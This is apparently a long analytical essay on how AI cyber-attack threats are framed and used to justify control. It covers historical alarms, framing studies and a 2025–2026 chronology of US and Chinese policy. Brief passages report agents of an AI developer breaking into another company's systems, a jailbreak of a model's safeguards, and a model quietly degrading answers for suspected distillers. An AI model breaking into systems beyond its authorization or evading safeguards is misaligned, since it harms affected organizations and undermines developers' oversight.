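The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Most experts had expected it to take four or five years, according to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project and trusted heavily in secrecy, had thought it might take twenty. Soviet spies had passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Secrecy thus gained little time, if any, beyond what physicists had expected without it. It may even have made the test more of a shock by encouraging officials to believe they had a secret to keep.

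Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but today only nine do. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 probably contributed little to this, since the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all built bombs by 1964. The difficulty of making fissionable material, American protection of allies and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 are better explanations. Strict control of fissionable material may have kept it from terrorists, though making a bomb is hard even for those who have it.

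That success may be hard to repeat with AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that states ran the early nuclear industry, whereas private companies develop most AI and already use it across the economy. Governments could also control the nuclear supply chain without disrupting much other business.

The armed forces benefited most from the monopoly. *Atomic governance*, a thesis based on archival research, finds that the military feared losing money and influence after the war and gained de facto control of the atomic program, although civilians managed it. The scientists gained public standing and new influence in Washington. These gains did not make the claim about defense less true.

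Secrecy also hid abuses. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the bomb program injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, most of whom did not know what it was. In April 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official ordered staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Neither reason concerned foreign enemies. In 1954, after Oppenheimer had opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, the commission revoked his security clearance, which ended his influence on policy. The government annulled that decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair.

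### Five cases compared

| Case | Claim | How true it was | Who gained | Measure | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War plans before 1914 | A fast attack will win the war | Mostly false: attackers took territory but not a quick victory | General staffs | Offensive plans and hurried mobilization | The battles of 1914 |
| The bomber, 1930s | Bombers will get through and cities will collapse within weeks | Half true: most night bombers got through, but cities held out | The Royal Air Force | Rearmament and civil defense; a plan for international control failed | Radar, and casualty data from real raids |
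| The missile gap, around 1960 | The Soviet Union will soon be far ahead in missiles | False about numbers; true that nobody could stop a missile | Kennedy, the US Air Force and, for a while, Khrushchev | A larger American missile force | Satellite photographs |
| Iraq, 2002–2003 | Iraq will soon have nuclear weapons, and retaliation will not deter it | Almost entirely false | Advocates of war, including Iraqi exiles | Invasion | The search for weapons after the invasion |
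| Atomic weapons after 1945 | No defense is possible, and no monopoly will last | Largely true | The armed forces and atomic scientists | State ownership and secrecy; a plan for international control failed | Nothing has overturned it; the Soviet test confirmed the part about monopoly |

Somebody gained from the claim in every case in the table, including the one where it was true, so a speaker's interest cannot show that a warning is false. The truth of a claim also did not settle what to do about it. In the four cases where the claim was inflated, physical evidence did more than debate to correct the mistake, and in two of them that evidence came only after the war had begun.

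Four of the five claims in the table were at least partly wrong, but that is not a reliable estimate of how often such claims are false, because it reflects which cases people write about. Suppose 50 of 100 alarms were sound and 50 were inflated. If historians wrote about 40 of the inflated ones, because they ended in war or scandal, and only 10 of the sound ones, then 80% of the well-known alarms would be inflated, compared with 50% of all alarms.

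Successful warnings are also easy to mistake for false ones. Before 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that could not handle the new date. Few systems failed, and many people decided the danger had been a hoax. A list of famous alarms also leaves out dangers that nobody warned about in time. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) complain in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that researchers neglect failed attempts at securitization.

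To estimate how often alarms are inflated, a researcher would have to list every warning of a certain kind before knowing how each turned out, and then check them all. The list could be, for example, every new weapon that a country's intelligence agencies called decisive over fifty years.

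## Text analysis and surveys: how the AI threat is framed and whether audiences accept it

Researchers can already study how speakers describe the danger of AI attack and how audiences respond. It is too early to compare most of these claims with what happened afterwards, as historians can do with older alarms.

### Threat language and risk language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, studied 25 American texts, including government documents, statements by scientists and technical experts, and press articles. They labeled passages with 30 codes and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. "Security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "control" 659 and "threat" 383.

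They use an existing distinction between three ways of talking about a problem:

| | Threat language | Risk language | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something that must survive | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something people can measure and adjust |
| What the speaker asks for | Defense against an outside danger | Better management and resilience | The best trade-off with other goods |
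| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | Precautions, such as safety margins | Compromise |

A speaker who says that a hostile state will use AI to black out American cities has named an enemy, and secrecy and speed then seem like natural responses. If the speaker instead says that power stations run on badly maintained software, they have described a condition that calls for inspections and spare equipment.

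"Control" appeared with "risk" 106 times and with "threat" 14 times, a difference partly explained by "risk" being the more common label. As a share of each label's total count, the figures are about 9% for "risk" and 4% for "threat", so "control" was still more than twice as common with "risk". "Security" was more common with "threat", at about 23% compared with about 13% for "risk".

Searching only for talk of enemies could therefore miss calls to control AI. But "control" could refer to government control of AI, export controls, or fear of AI escaping human control. The totals do not separate these meanings, so they are weak evidence about who the speakers thought should hold the technology.

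Comparing individual documents is more informative. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32% of the labels and "militarization" 1.60%. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.34% and "militarization" 10.67%. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think each body's mandate helps explain the difference. They also suggest that President Trump's first administration used more threat language than Biden's, but they call the evidence inconclusive. A 2020 order by Trump fits the risk pattern better than the threat pattern.

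Counting words is not enough to classify the texts as threat or risk language. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement never uses the word "threat", but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as threat language because it invokes extinction and calls for urgent action. They classify statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety as risk language, although those also warn of existential danger, because they call for governance without extraordinary measures. Another reader might put both in the same group. The article reports no test of whether an independent second coder would label the texts the same way.

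Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk language because threat language sustains a feeling of crisis, helps governments bypass ordinary decisions and draws resources away from other needs. They think rival states can agree more easily on managing a shared risk than on defeating each other. They concede that risk language can make insecurity seem permanent and encourage people to police themselves. They therefore propose moving AI gradually into ordinary politics.

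They give an example of where ordinary politics might stop. Requiring developers of large models to report their training and test results resembles what governments already ask of drug and aircraft makers. Having a government register, monitor and control every model above some level of ability would probably require securitization first.

Analyzing the 25 texts does not test whether risk language leads to better policy. That would require comparing what governments did after using each kind of language. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe a case where threat language could help everyone. If the United States made AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, the same precautions would make the models harder for terrorists to steal. Both authors work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the study and has a professional interest in risk management.

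### "Safety" in the United States, the European Union and China

Governments may use the same word for different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the United States, the European Union and China, covering 2023 to 2025. The texts included the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program moved a window of 15 terms through each collection and recorded which terms appeared in it together. Guo and Zhang then measured whether two terms, x and y, met more often than chance would predict:

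NPMI = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score, normalized pointwise mutual information, is 0 if the terms appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always appear together. For example, if each term is in 10% of the windows, we would expect them to appear together in 1% by chance. If they actually appear together in 5%, the score is about 0.54.

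The table shows the term most closely associated with "safety" in each collection. The last column is calculated from the frequencies and window counts that Guo and Zhang report.

| Collection | Closest term to "safety" | Score | Approximate number of times that term occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health | 0.517 | 83 |
| United States | Robustness | 0.383 | 1 |
| China | Stability | 0.242 | 9 |

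Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to engineer and improve, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They argue that governments can agree on a vocabulary and still write incompatible rules, because each regulates a different thing. The Chinese term *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes it easier to treat a technical fault and a political danger as the same kind of problem.

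The European result has good support, and in the Chinese texts nearly every use of "stability" is close to *anquan*. The American result is much weaker. "Safety" occurs only 26 times in the American collection. The two closest terms, "robustness" and then "reliability", each appear in 15 windows, which is what a single use of a word produces when the window moves one term at a time. These counts could come from one passage that uses all three words close together, which is too little evidence to show how a whole government thinks about safety.

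Guo and Zhang also assume that all three governments have already securitized AI, but certifying a product is ordinary regulation, not an extraordinary measure. Attack is a minor subject in these collections. Guo and Zhang list about 50 leading terms for each collection, and "attack" is among them only in China's, where it occurs 20 times and *anquan* occurs 196 times. The texts in both studies predate the announcement of Mythos Preview, so neither study can show how officials changed their language afterwards.

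### What word counts cannot show

Word counts cannot show whether a speaker is sincere, because a frightened engineer and a lobbyist who wants to keep out competitors could publish the same sentence.

Counting words cannot show whether a warning is true either. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many made bold claims with little support, though a badly argued warning can still be correct. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, which makes the findings less dependent on one person's judgment. The review mainly covered fears that AI will escape human control, rather than fears that people will use it to attack.

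In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) studied 31 texts by prominent commentators on technology, including 13 by enthusiasts and 10 by people with deeply negative views of AI's future. They argue that the texts share assumptions about time that leave less room for democratic intervention. This is plausible, since people who think the future is settled have less reason to debate it. But the study covers only what commentators wrote, so separate evidence is needed to show whether readers became less willing to support a law.

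### How people respond to cyberattacks

*Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies* (Snider, Shandler and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing an effect on policy preferences. The researchers randomly assigned 1,022 Israelis to different conditions, using simulated television reports of lethal and nonlethal cyberattacks on national infrastructure. Seeing reports of attacks increased support for strict cybersecurity rules, apparently because it made people feel more threatened. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because the researchers could not randomly assign how threatened people felt.

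The kind of attack affected which rules people wanted. People tended to favor requiring the government to alert citizens to cyberattacks after reports of lethal attacks, and gave more support to oversight policies after reports of nonlethal ones. A duty to alert citizens limits what a government can keep secret, so frightened people may demand more from their government as well as allow it more power. The experiment shows the direction in which opinion moved, but a policy can gain support and still lack a majority.

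People may already be inclined to believe that attackers are unstoppable. Shandler, Dor and Canetti (2022), in *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks*, report that the public finds cyberattacks more threatening than Covid-19 or North Korean nuclear weapons. They write that people see cyberattackers as "near-omniscient" and able to avoid detection easily. But someone who believes this might still think that backups would limit the damage. The finding also describes a belief people already hold, so it cannot show how they respond when a speaker tells them defense is impossible.

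If people hear such warnings for years without experiencing a catastrophe, they might stop listening. *Breaking the Myth of Cyber Doom* (2021), by Miguel Alberto Gomez and Christopher Whyte, argues that new threats can come to seem normal as people get used to them. *Understanding public reactions to cybersecurity incidents*, Real Instituto Elcano's overview of the wider research, finds that people are apprehensive but respond to incidents with a fair amount of nuance.

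Dor, Shandler and colleagues (2024), in *Fear over facts*, surveyed people immediately before and after a real cyberattack on an Israeli hospital. Those who already considered cyberattacks threatening became more worried, while those who had considered them harmless became more certain that they were harmless. An average could hide both changes because they would offset each other. A speaker who cites such an attack as proof of unstoppable danger may therefore persuade mainly people who already agreed.

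Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer (2023) point out that calling a cyberattack "terrorism" allows a government to use heavy-handed counterterrorism powers and makes the public feel more threatened. So an official who wants those powers has a reason to prefer that word, even when "crime" would describe the attack equally well.

### How people respond to warnings about AI

The largest of these experiments is about AI itself. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three studies with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines and short introductions about existential danger from AI. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms, such as bias, or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

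The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, modest effects equal to 6% or 7% of the scale's range. The third study also found a rise of 0.31 on a scale from 1 to 10, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, an uncorrected 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives on average.

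Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence for the common criticism that existential warnings distract people from present harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10, a result that narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which was indistinguishable from no effect. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

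These results are good evidence that a few headlines can change what people believe about AI, at least briefly, but much weaker evidence about emergency powers. The second study also asked about support for AI policies, but the article does not report the answers. The studies also do not test how people respond to the claim that AI will be used for attacks that nobody can stop.

Polls show that many people accept general statements about danger from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares several groups' responses to the Center for AI Safety's statement. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with it, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Among 89 people who attended a Harvard event on AI risk, agreement rose from 93% before the event to 96% afterwards, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Attendees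 were probably already interested in the subject, so these increases are weak evidence of how the wider public would respond.

People can also agree that extinction deserves attention without giving anything up or committing to a particular measure. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organizations that want more public engagement with AI, write that warnings about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilization. They found that people became more concerned when messages dealt with closer harms, such as losing a job. Their admission is more credible because campaigners would probably prefer to report that their warnings worked.

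Experts are divided about which dangers matter most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose their three main concerns for the next five years from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power at 23.5%, a difference of about nine people. Random choices would have given each item 12.5%, so both stood out, but neither came close to a majority. Advocates who cite expert concern about attack to justify concentrated control should also mention that nearly as many experts were concerned about concentrated power.

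### An experiment on the claim that no defense is possible

None of these studies isolates the effect of claiming that no defense is possible, or reports how that claim changes support for restricting access to AI models, banning open-weight models or putting AI under state control. A television report about a deadly cyberattack combines several messages, including that people died, that the attackers were skilled and that this particular defense failed. If viewers then support stricter rules, researchers cannot tell which message persuaded them.

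A better experiment would give everyone the same account of an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, with the same number of deaths. Researchers would randomly assign participants to read one of three endings:

- Hospitals can stop most attacks like this if they install repairs promptly.
- Attackers have the advantage now, but experts expect defenders to catch up within two years.
- No defense will ever be able to keep up with attacks like this.

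Participants would first say how likely and harmful they think future attacks are, and whether they believe the claim about defense. They would then rate several measures separately: public money for faster repairs, temporary limits on who can use a model, a permanent ban on publishing powerful models, and government ownership of them. The survey should also ask whether the government may act without a legislative vote, to help distinguish support for a strict law from acceptance of an extraordinary measure.

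If the claim that defense is impossible has an effect of its own, people who read the third ending should support permanent control more than those who read the second. If they instead support every measure less, the claim may have made them fatalistic. If all three groups want the same controls, the description of the attack or people's existing opinions probably matter more than the claim about defense.

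The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 40% of people support a permanent ban after reading that defenders will catch up, and 45% after reading that they never will. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,530 people in each group, or roughly 4,600 across all three groups. That is slightly fewer than the 4,800 in the third study by Hoes and Gilardi.

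The results would be more useful if half of each group then read a reply from an independent engineer who disputes the claim about defense, which would test whether public criticism can undo the claim's effect. A second survey a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

The enabling audience is usually not the general public but legislators and officials, who have advisers, party loyalties and careers to consider. Researchers could run a smaller survey of legislative staff, but a real vote would be better evidence, especially if legislators had to choose between permanent control and a temporary restriction.

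## What governments and companies did in the name of AI attack, 2025–2026

The White House, the Commerce Department and companies decided on the main American measures against AI attack in 2026 without a vote in Congress. Over the previous year, federal policy had mostly been to leave AI alone. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, which had required companies to share safety test results with the government (Aletihad, 2026). His administration also declined to enforce a rule from the same month imposing export controls on model weights, and its AI Action Plan supported open-weight models.

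### The gated release of April 2026

Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview changed the debate, although they were milder than the reaction to them. Anthropic warned that the consequences for "economies, public safety, and national security" could be severe once abilities like Mythos Preview's spread, but it did not call defense hopeless. It wrote that "for cyber defenders to come out ahead, we need to act now", because securing the world's software might take years while models would improve substantially within months.

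In the announcement, Anthropic also called the new abilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. The case for letting defenders search their own software first doesn't depend on this argument about rivalry between states.

This was a mild step by the theory's tests, because Anthropic was only choosing its customers and did not warn of a threat to anyone's survival. On 6 October it made access more routine by opening a three-tier program in which security teams can apply for the level their work requires. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, although it suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over such projects.

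### The executive order of June

In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Trump was due to sign a wider order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but canceled because he disliked the text. Newsday quotes him as saying the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. The revised order he signed on 2 June cut the government review period from 90 days to 30, which Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), quoting Politico, calls a victory for the industry.

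Accounts differ on whether the order compels developers to do anything. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes it as mandating a clearinghouse to coordinate federal screening of selected models before release. The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not bear this out. It contains plenty of commands, but they are addressed to federal agencies:

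- The Treasury and other agencies must form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Screening models is not among its tasks.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which AI models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process to assess their cyber abilities.
- Agencies must design a voluntary framework for developers. Those who take part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

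The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The 30 days run before a gated release, which may come well before a public one. A developer who takes part gives officials access first and a say in who gets it next. This is a limited and voluntary form of concentrated control, but outsiders cannot check why a model crossed the threshold, because the tests are secret.

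The order refers to "new national security considerations", which falls far short of claiming that survival is at stake. Google and Anthropic both welcomed it, but this is weak evidence that the warnings had persuaded the industry. The order placed fewer demands on companies than the earlier draft, so they had good reason to welcome it anyway.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards that passed risky questions to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. The order also covered foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States. The company could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

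According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and said other public models could do the same. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which relies on press reports, describes a more serious bypass that gave access to the model's full ability to find unknown flaws and write exploits. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but outsiders could not check its account against the letter because the letter gave no details.

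The department claimed two existing powers. One lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require licenses when goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The lawyers at Mayer Brown found the use of these powers new in several respects:

- The department had apparently never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
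- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.
- The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person in the world.

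This directive was the closest the American government came to an extraordinary measure over AI attack in 2026. But an agency can read its powers more broadly than before without breaking the law, and Mayer Brown thought the concern about foreign military intelligence had some factual basis. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the directive exceeds the statute.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Bove (2026) reports that he also credited two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which could mean better safeguards or something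 much broader. The withdrawal may leave the court with nothing to decide, so the department could impose the same kind of controls again.

Officials needed very little public argument to do this. They gave no speech about survival and held no vote, and the only acceptance they needed was Anthropic's compliance with a legal order. Researchers who look for securitization in speeches would find almost nothing here, which supports Didier Bigo's argument that officials can create security controls through administrative routine. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts.

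The episode may also have made developers feel pressure to comply with the voluntary order. On the day of Lutnick's first concession, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The developer called this a short-term step toward wider release. A competitor had lost its leading product overnight two weeks earlier, which would make such a request harder to refuse, though there is no evidence that the developer complied for this reason.

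### OpenAI restricts some of Astra's abilities

OpenAI restricted particular abilities instead of a whole model. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its coming model, Astra, had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber ability in its safety rules. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did reach this level. A model qualifies if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them without human help.

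OpenAI planned to release Astra soon, but to let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and then extend that access to more defenders. According to Fortune (2026), the testers included the American government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organizations. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work. Like Anthropic in April, it was using its ordinary right to choose its customers, and it warned of severe harm without mentioning survival.

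OpenAI's account of the danger differed from Anthropic's in April. OpenAI wanted to guard against harmful actions the model might take without anyone's authorization, as well as against malicious users. After its own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August.

Choosing trustworthy customers does nothing about that second danger, which exists inside the developer's own systems before anyone else gets the model. Advocates of concentrated control can fairly reply that a few developers are easier to inspect than hundreds, but their case then depends on inspection rather than on how trustworthy those few developers are.

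### When alarm did not produce binding rules

By September the heads of two leading developers, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, were asking for government guardrails, according to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Trump instead signed a one-page voluntary accord on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI.

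According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattack and biological attack, and to keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team would check that the controls work, an outside auditor would assess them, and a committee of the company's board would oversee both. Under the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

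Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to "self-police", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. Earlier that day he had said the country should not "stifle" AI with restrictions. Asked why the rules were not tougher, he replied that the chief executives "love" America. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

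This is good evidence that alarm does not always succeed. The speakers had authority because they built the systems they were warning about, and recent break-ins by AI agents made the danger easier to believe. The president, whose agreement they most needed, still refused binding rules. His competing fear was that the United States would lose its lead over China, which had also led him to cancel the signing in May. Nathan Sears's account of macrosecuritization fits this well, because concern for the nation's position outweighed a danger that all nations share.

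The request for guardrails is an imperfect example of a failed securitizing move, because it is closer to a request for ordinary regulation than for emergency powers. But its failure shows that the administration was unwilling to impose rules on the whole industry in September, even though it had been willing to take one company's product off the market in June.

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. He had just ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", even for today's systems. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force with three other officials. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027,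 to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests the government sees AI as a security matter, and Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* quotes a remit that includes "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". But Trump said the Force's purpose was to keep America ahead, and consulting interest groups before writing a report is ordinary politics. In early December the companies told the government they would set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that they also wanted the independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January.

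Other agencies have mostly relied on existing law and better defenses. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate prosecutions of people who misuse AI. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies confirmed that American AI developers had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The discoveries could easily have caused alarm, since cryptography protects most digital communication. The agencies expected criminals and hostile states to get the same AI abilities eventually, and asked government and industry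 to upgrade their systems faster. They did not identify the affected cryptography, so outsiders had to take their assessment on trust, as they had with the emergency claimed in the June directive.

### China's draft ban and the fight over open weights

In the autumn of 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The proposal could also limit the use abroad of language models that the ministry considers "world-leading." In response, Ding and Anderson report in Bloomberg, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

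The draft probably does not explain all of this caution. Z.AI had already reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organizations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August. Tencent's chief AI scientist said publicly that models would soon be able to do real harm. It is also hard to tell whether companies are persuaded or just obeying when they follow a proposal from a government that can punish them. Stritzel raised this problem about audiences under dictators.

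The draft appears to be ordinary rulemaking, and its main ban is on exports. Chinese agencies and companies could presumably keep using the same tools at home. An analyst who tracks cyber activity in the region told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards these abilities as strategic assets. The ban could therefore keep weapons from criminals abroad and preserve an advantage for the Chinese state.

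On 20 November the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. In their foreword, the chairmen compare these models to equipment from the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen expect the models to be harder to remove, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from.

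AI companies also warn about attack. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

Dependence on a Chinese supplier and free tools for attackers are separate dangers that need different remedies. If Congress barred American companies from using Zhipu's model, that would reduce dependence, but criminals who already have a copy could still use the model, while American defenders would lose it. The committees' first recommendation is to build an American alternative. They also recommend tracking which models companies use, sharing threat information and strengthening defenses. A congressional report can't suspend rules by itself, and any new law would still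 need a vote.

The best argument for restricting open weights is that nobody can recall a published model once thousands of people have downloaded it, even if it turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought. By contrast, Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening.

The Stimson Center opposes restrictions partly because openness has security benefits. Outside researchers can examine an open model and find problems its developer missed. People can also run it privately and adapt it cheaply, which matters in countries that cannot afford the leading closed models. If American developers stopped publishing, the center expects those countries to turn to Chinese models and the United States to lose influence.

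An American ban would also not cover its most important current target, Zhipu's model, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology judged the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. Only Beijing can stop a Chinese company from publishing in China, so its draft ban, whatever the motives behind it, might keep more attack tools from criminals than a ban on American developers would.

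Developers can also remove material about attacks from a model's training data before publishing the model. The founder of a Chinese AI safety firm told Ding and Anderson that this balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no method can eliminate the risk.

### Restricting models or strengthening defenses

The Stimson Center's larger argument against gating is that gated releases and export controls put power in the hands of a few companies and agencies without fixing the weaknesses that make attacks so damaging. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that open models trail the leading ones by only six to nine months, so restriction delays wide access only briefly. If governments spend those months controlling access, defenders will be no better prepared when similar models become widely available.

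Events have supported the claim about timing. If the American developer's comparison is right, an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview at building exploits about five months after Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, slightly sooner than Lambert's estimate implied.

The evidence about power is also fairly strong. In June, a single letter ended access to a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The letter followed a public clash over the military use of Anthropic's models, so the center worries that officials could use such controls to punish a company that displeases them, though it does not show that they did so in this case.

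Companies can misuse control over access too. At first, Fable 5 quietly gave weaker answers to people who seemed to be using it to train other models. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologized and began telling users when this happened.

The claim that restriction takes money from defense has less support. The center points out that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), although the June order gives that agency much of the defensive work. The proposed cut shows a government neglecting resilience, but not that it did so because it was relying on restriction. Project Glasswing combined restriction with support for defense, since Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups along with the free use of its model. The June order also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community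 banks and local utilities get defensive tools, but it provided no new money for this. It only called for officials to find out whether existing grants could pay for AI tools that detect flaws.

The case for gating as a head start is that defenders can repair flaws before attackers catch up. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic reported it privately and published the details only after the maintainers had repaired it. For many flaws that still needed repair, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint of the hidden report. Once the report comes out, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that Anthropic did not write it afterwards. This partly solves the problem of secret evidence, though outsiders cannot judge how serious a flaw is until its details are public.

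The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind. It therefore disagrees with defenders of gating mostly about how long restriction should last and what should happen in the meantime.

An example with invented numbers shows why both matter. Suppose that software contains 1,000 serious flaws, that trusted partners repair 40 a week, and that attackers get an equally good model after 22 weeks. The partners have repaired 880 flaws by then. But an organization that installs patches every 13 weeks may have last done so in week nine, when only 360 repairs existed, leaving 640 flaws open on its machines. If it patches every four weeks instead, it has at least 720 repairs and no more than 280 open flaws. To be sure of the same result while patching every 13 weeks, it would need restricted access to last nine weeks longer.

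## Who gains from the claim, and what a speaker's interest proves

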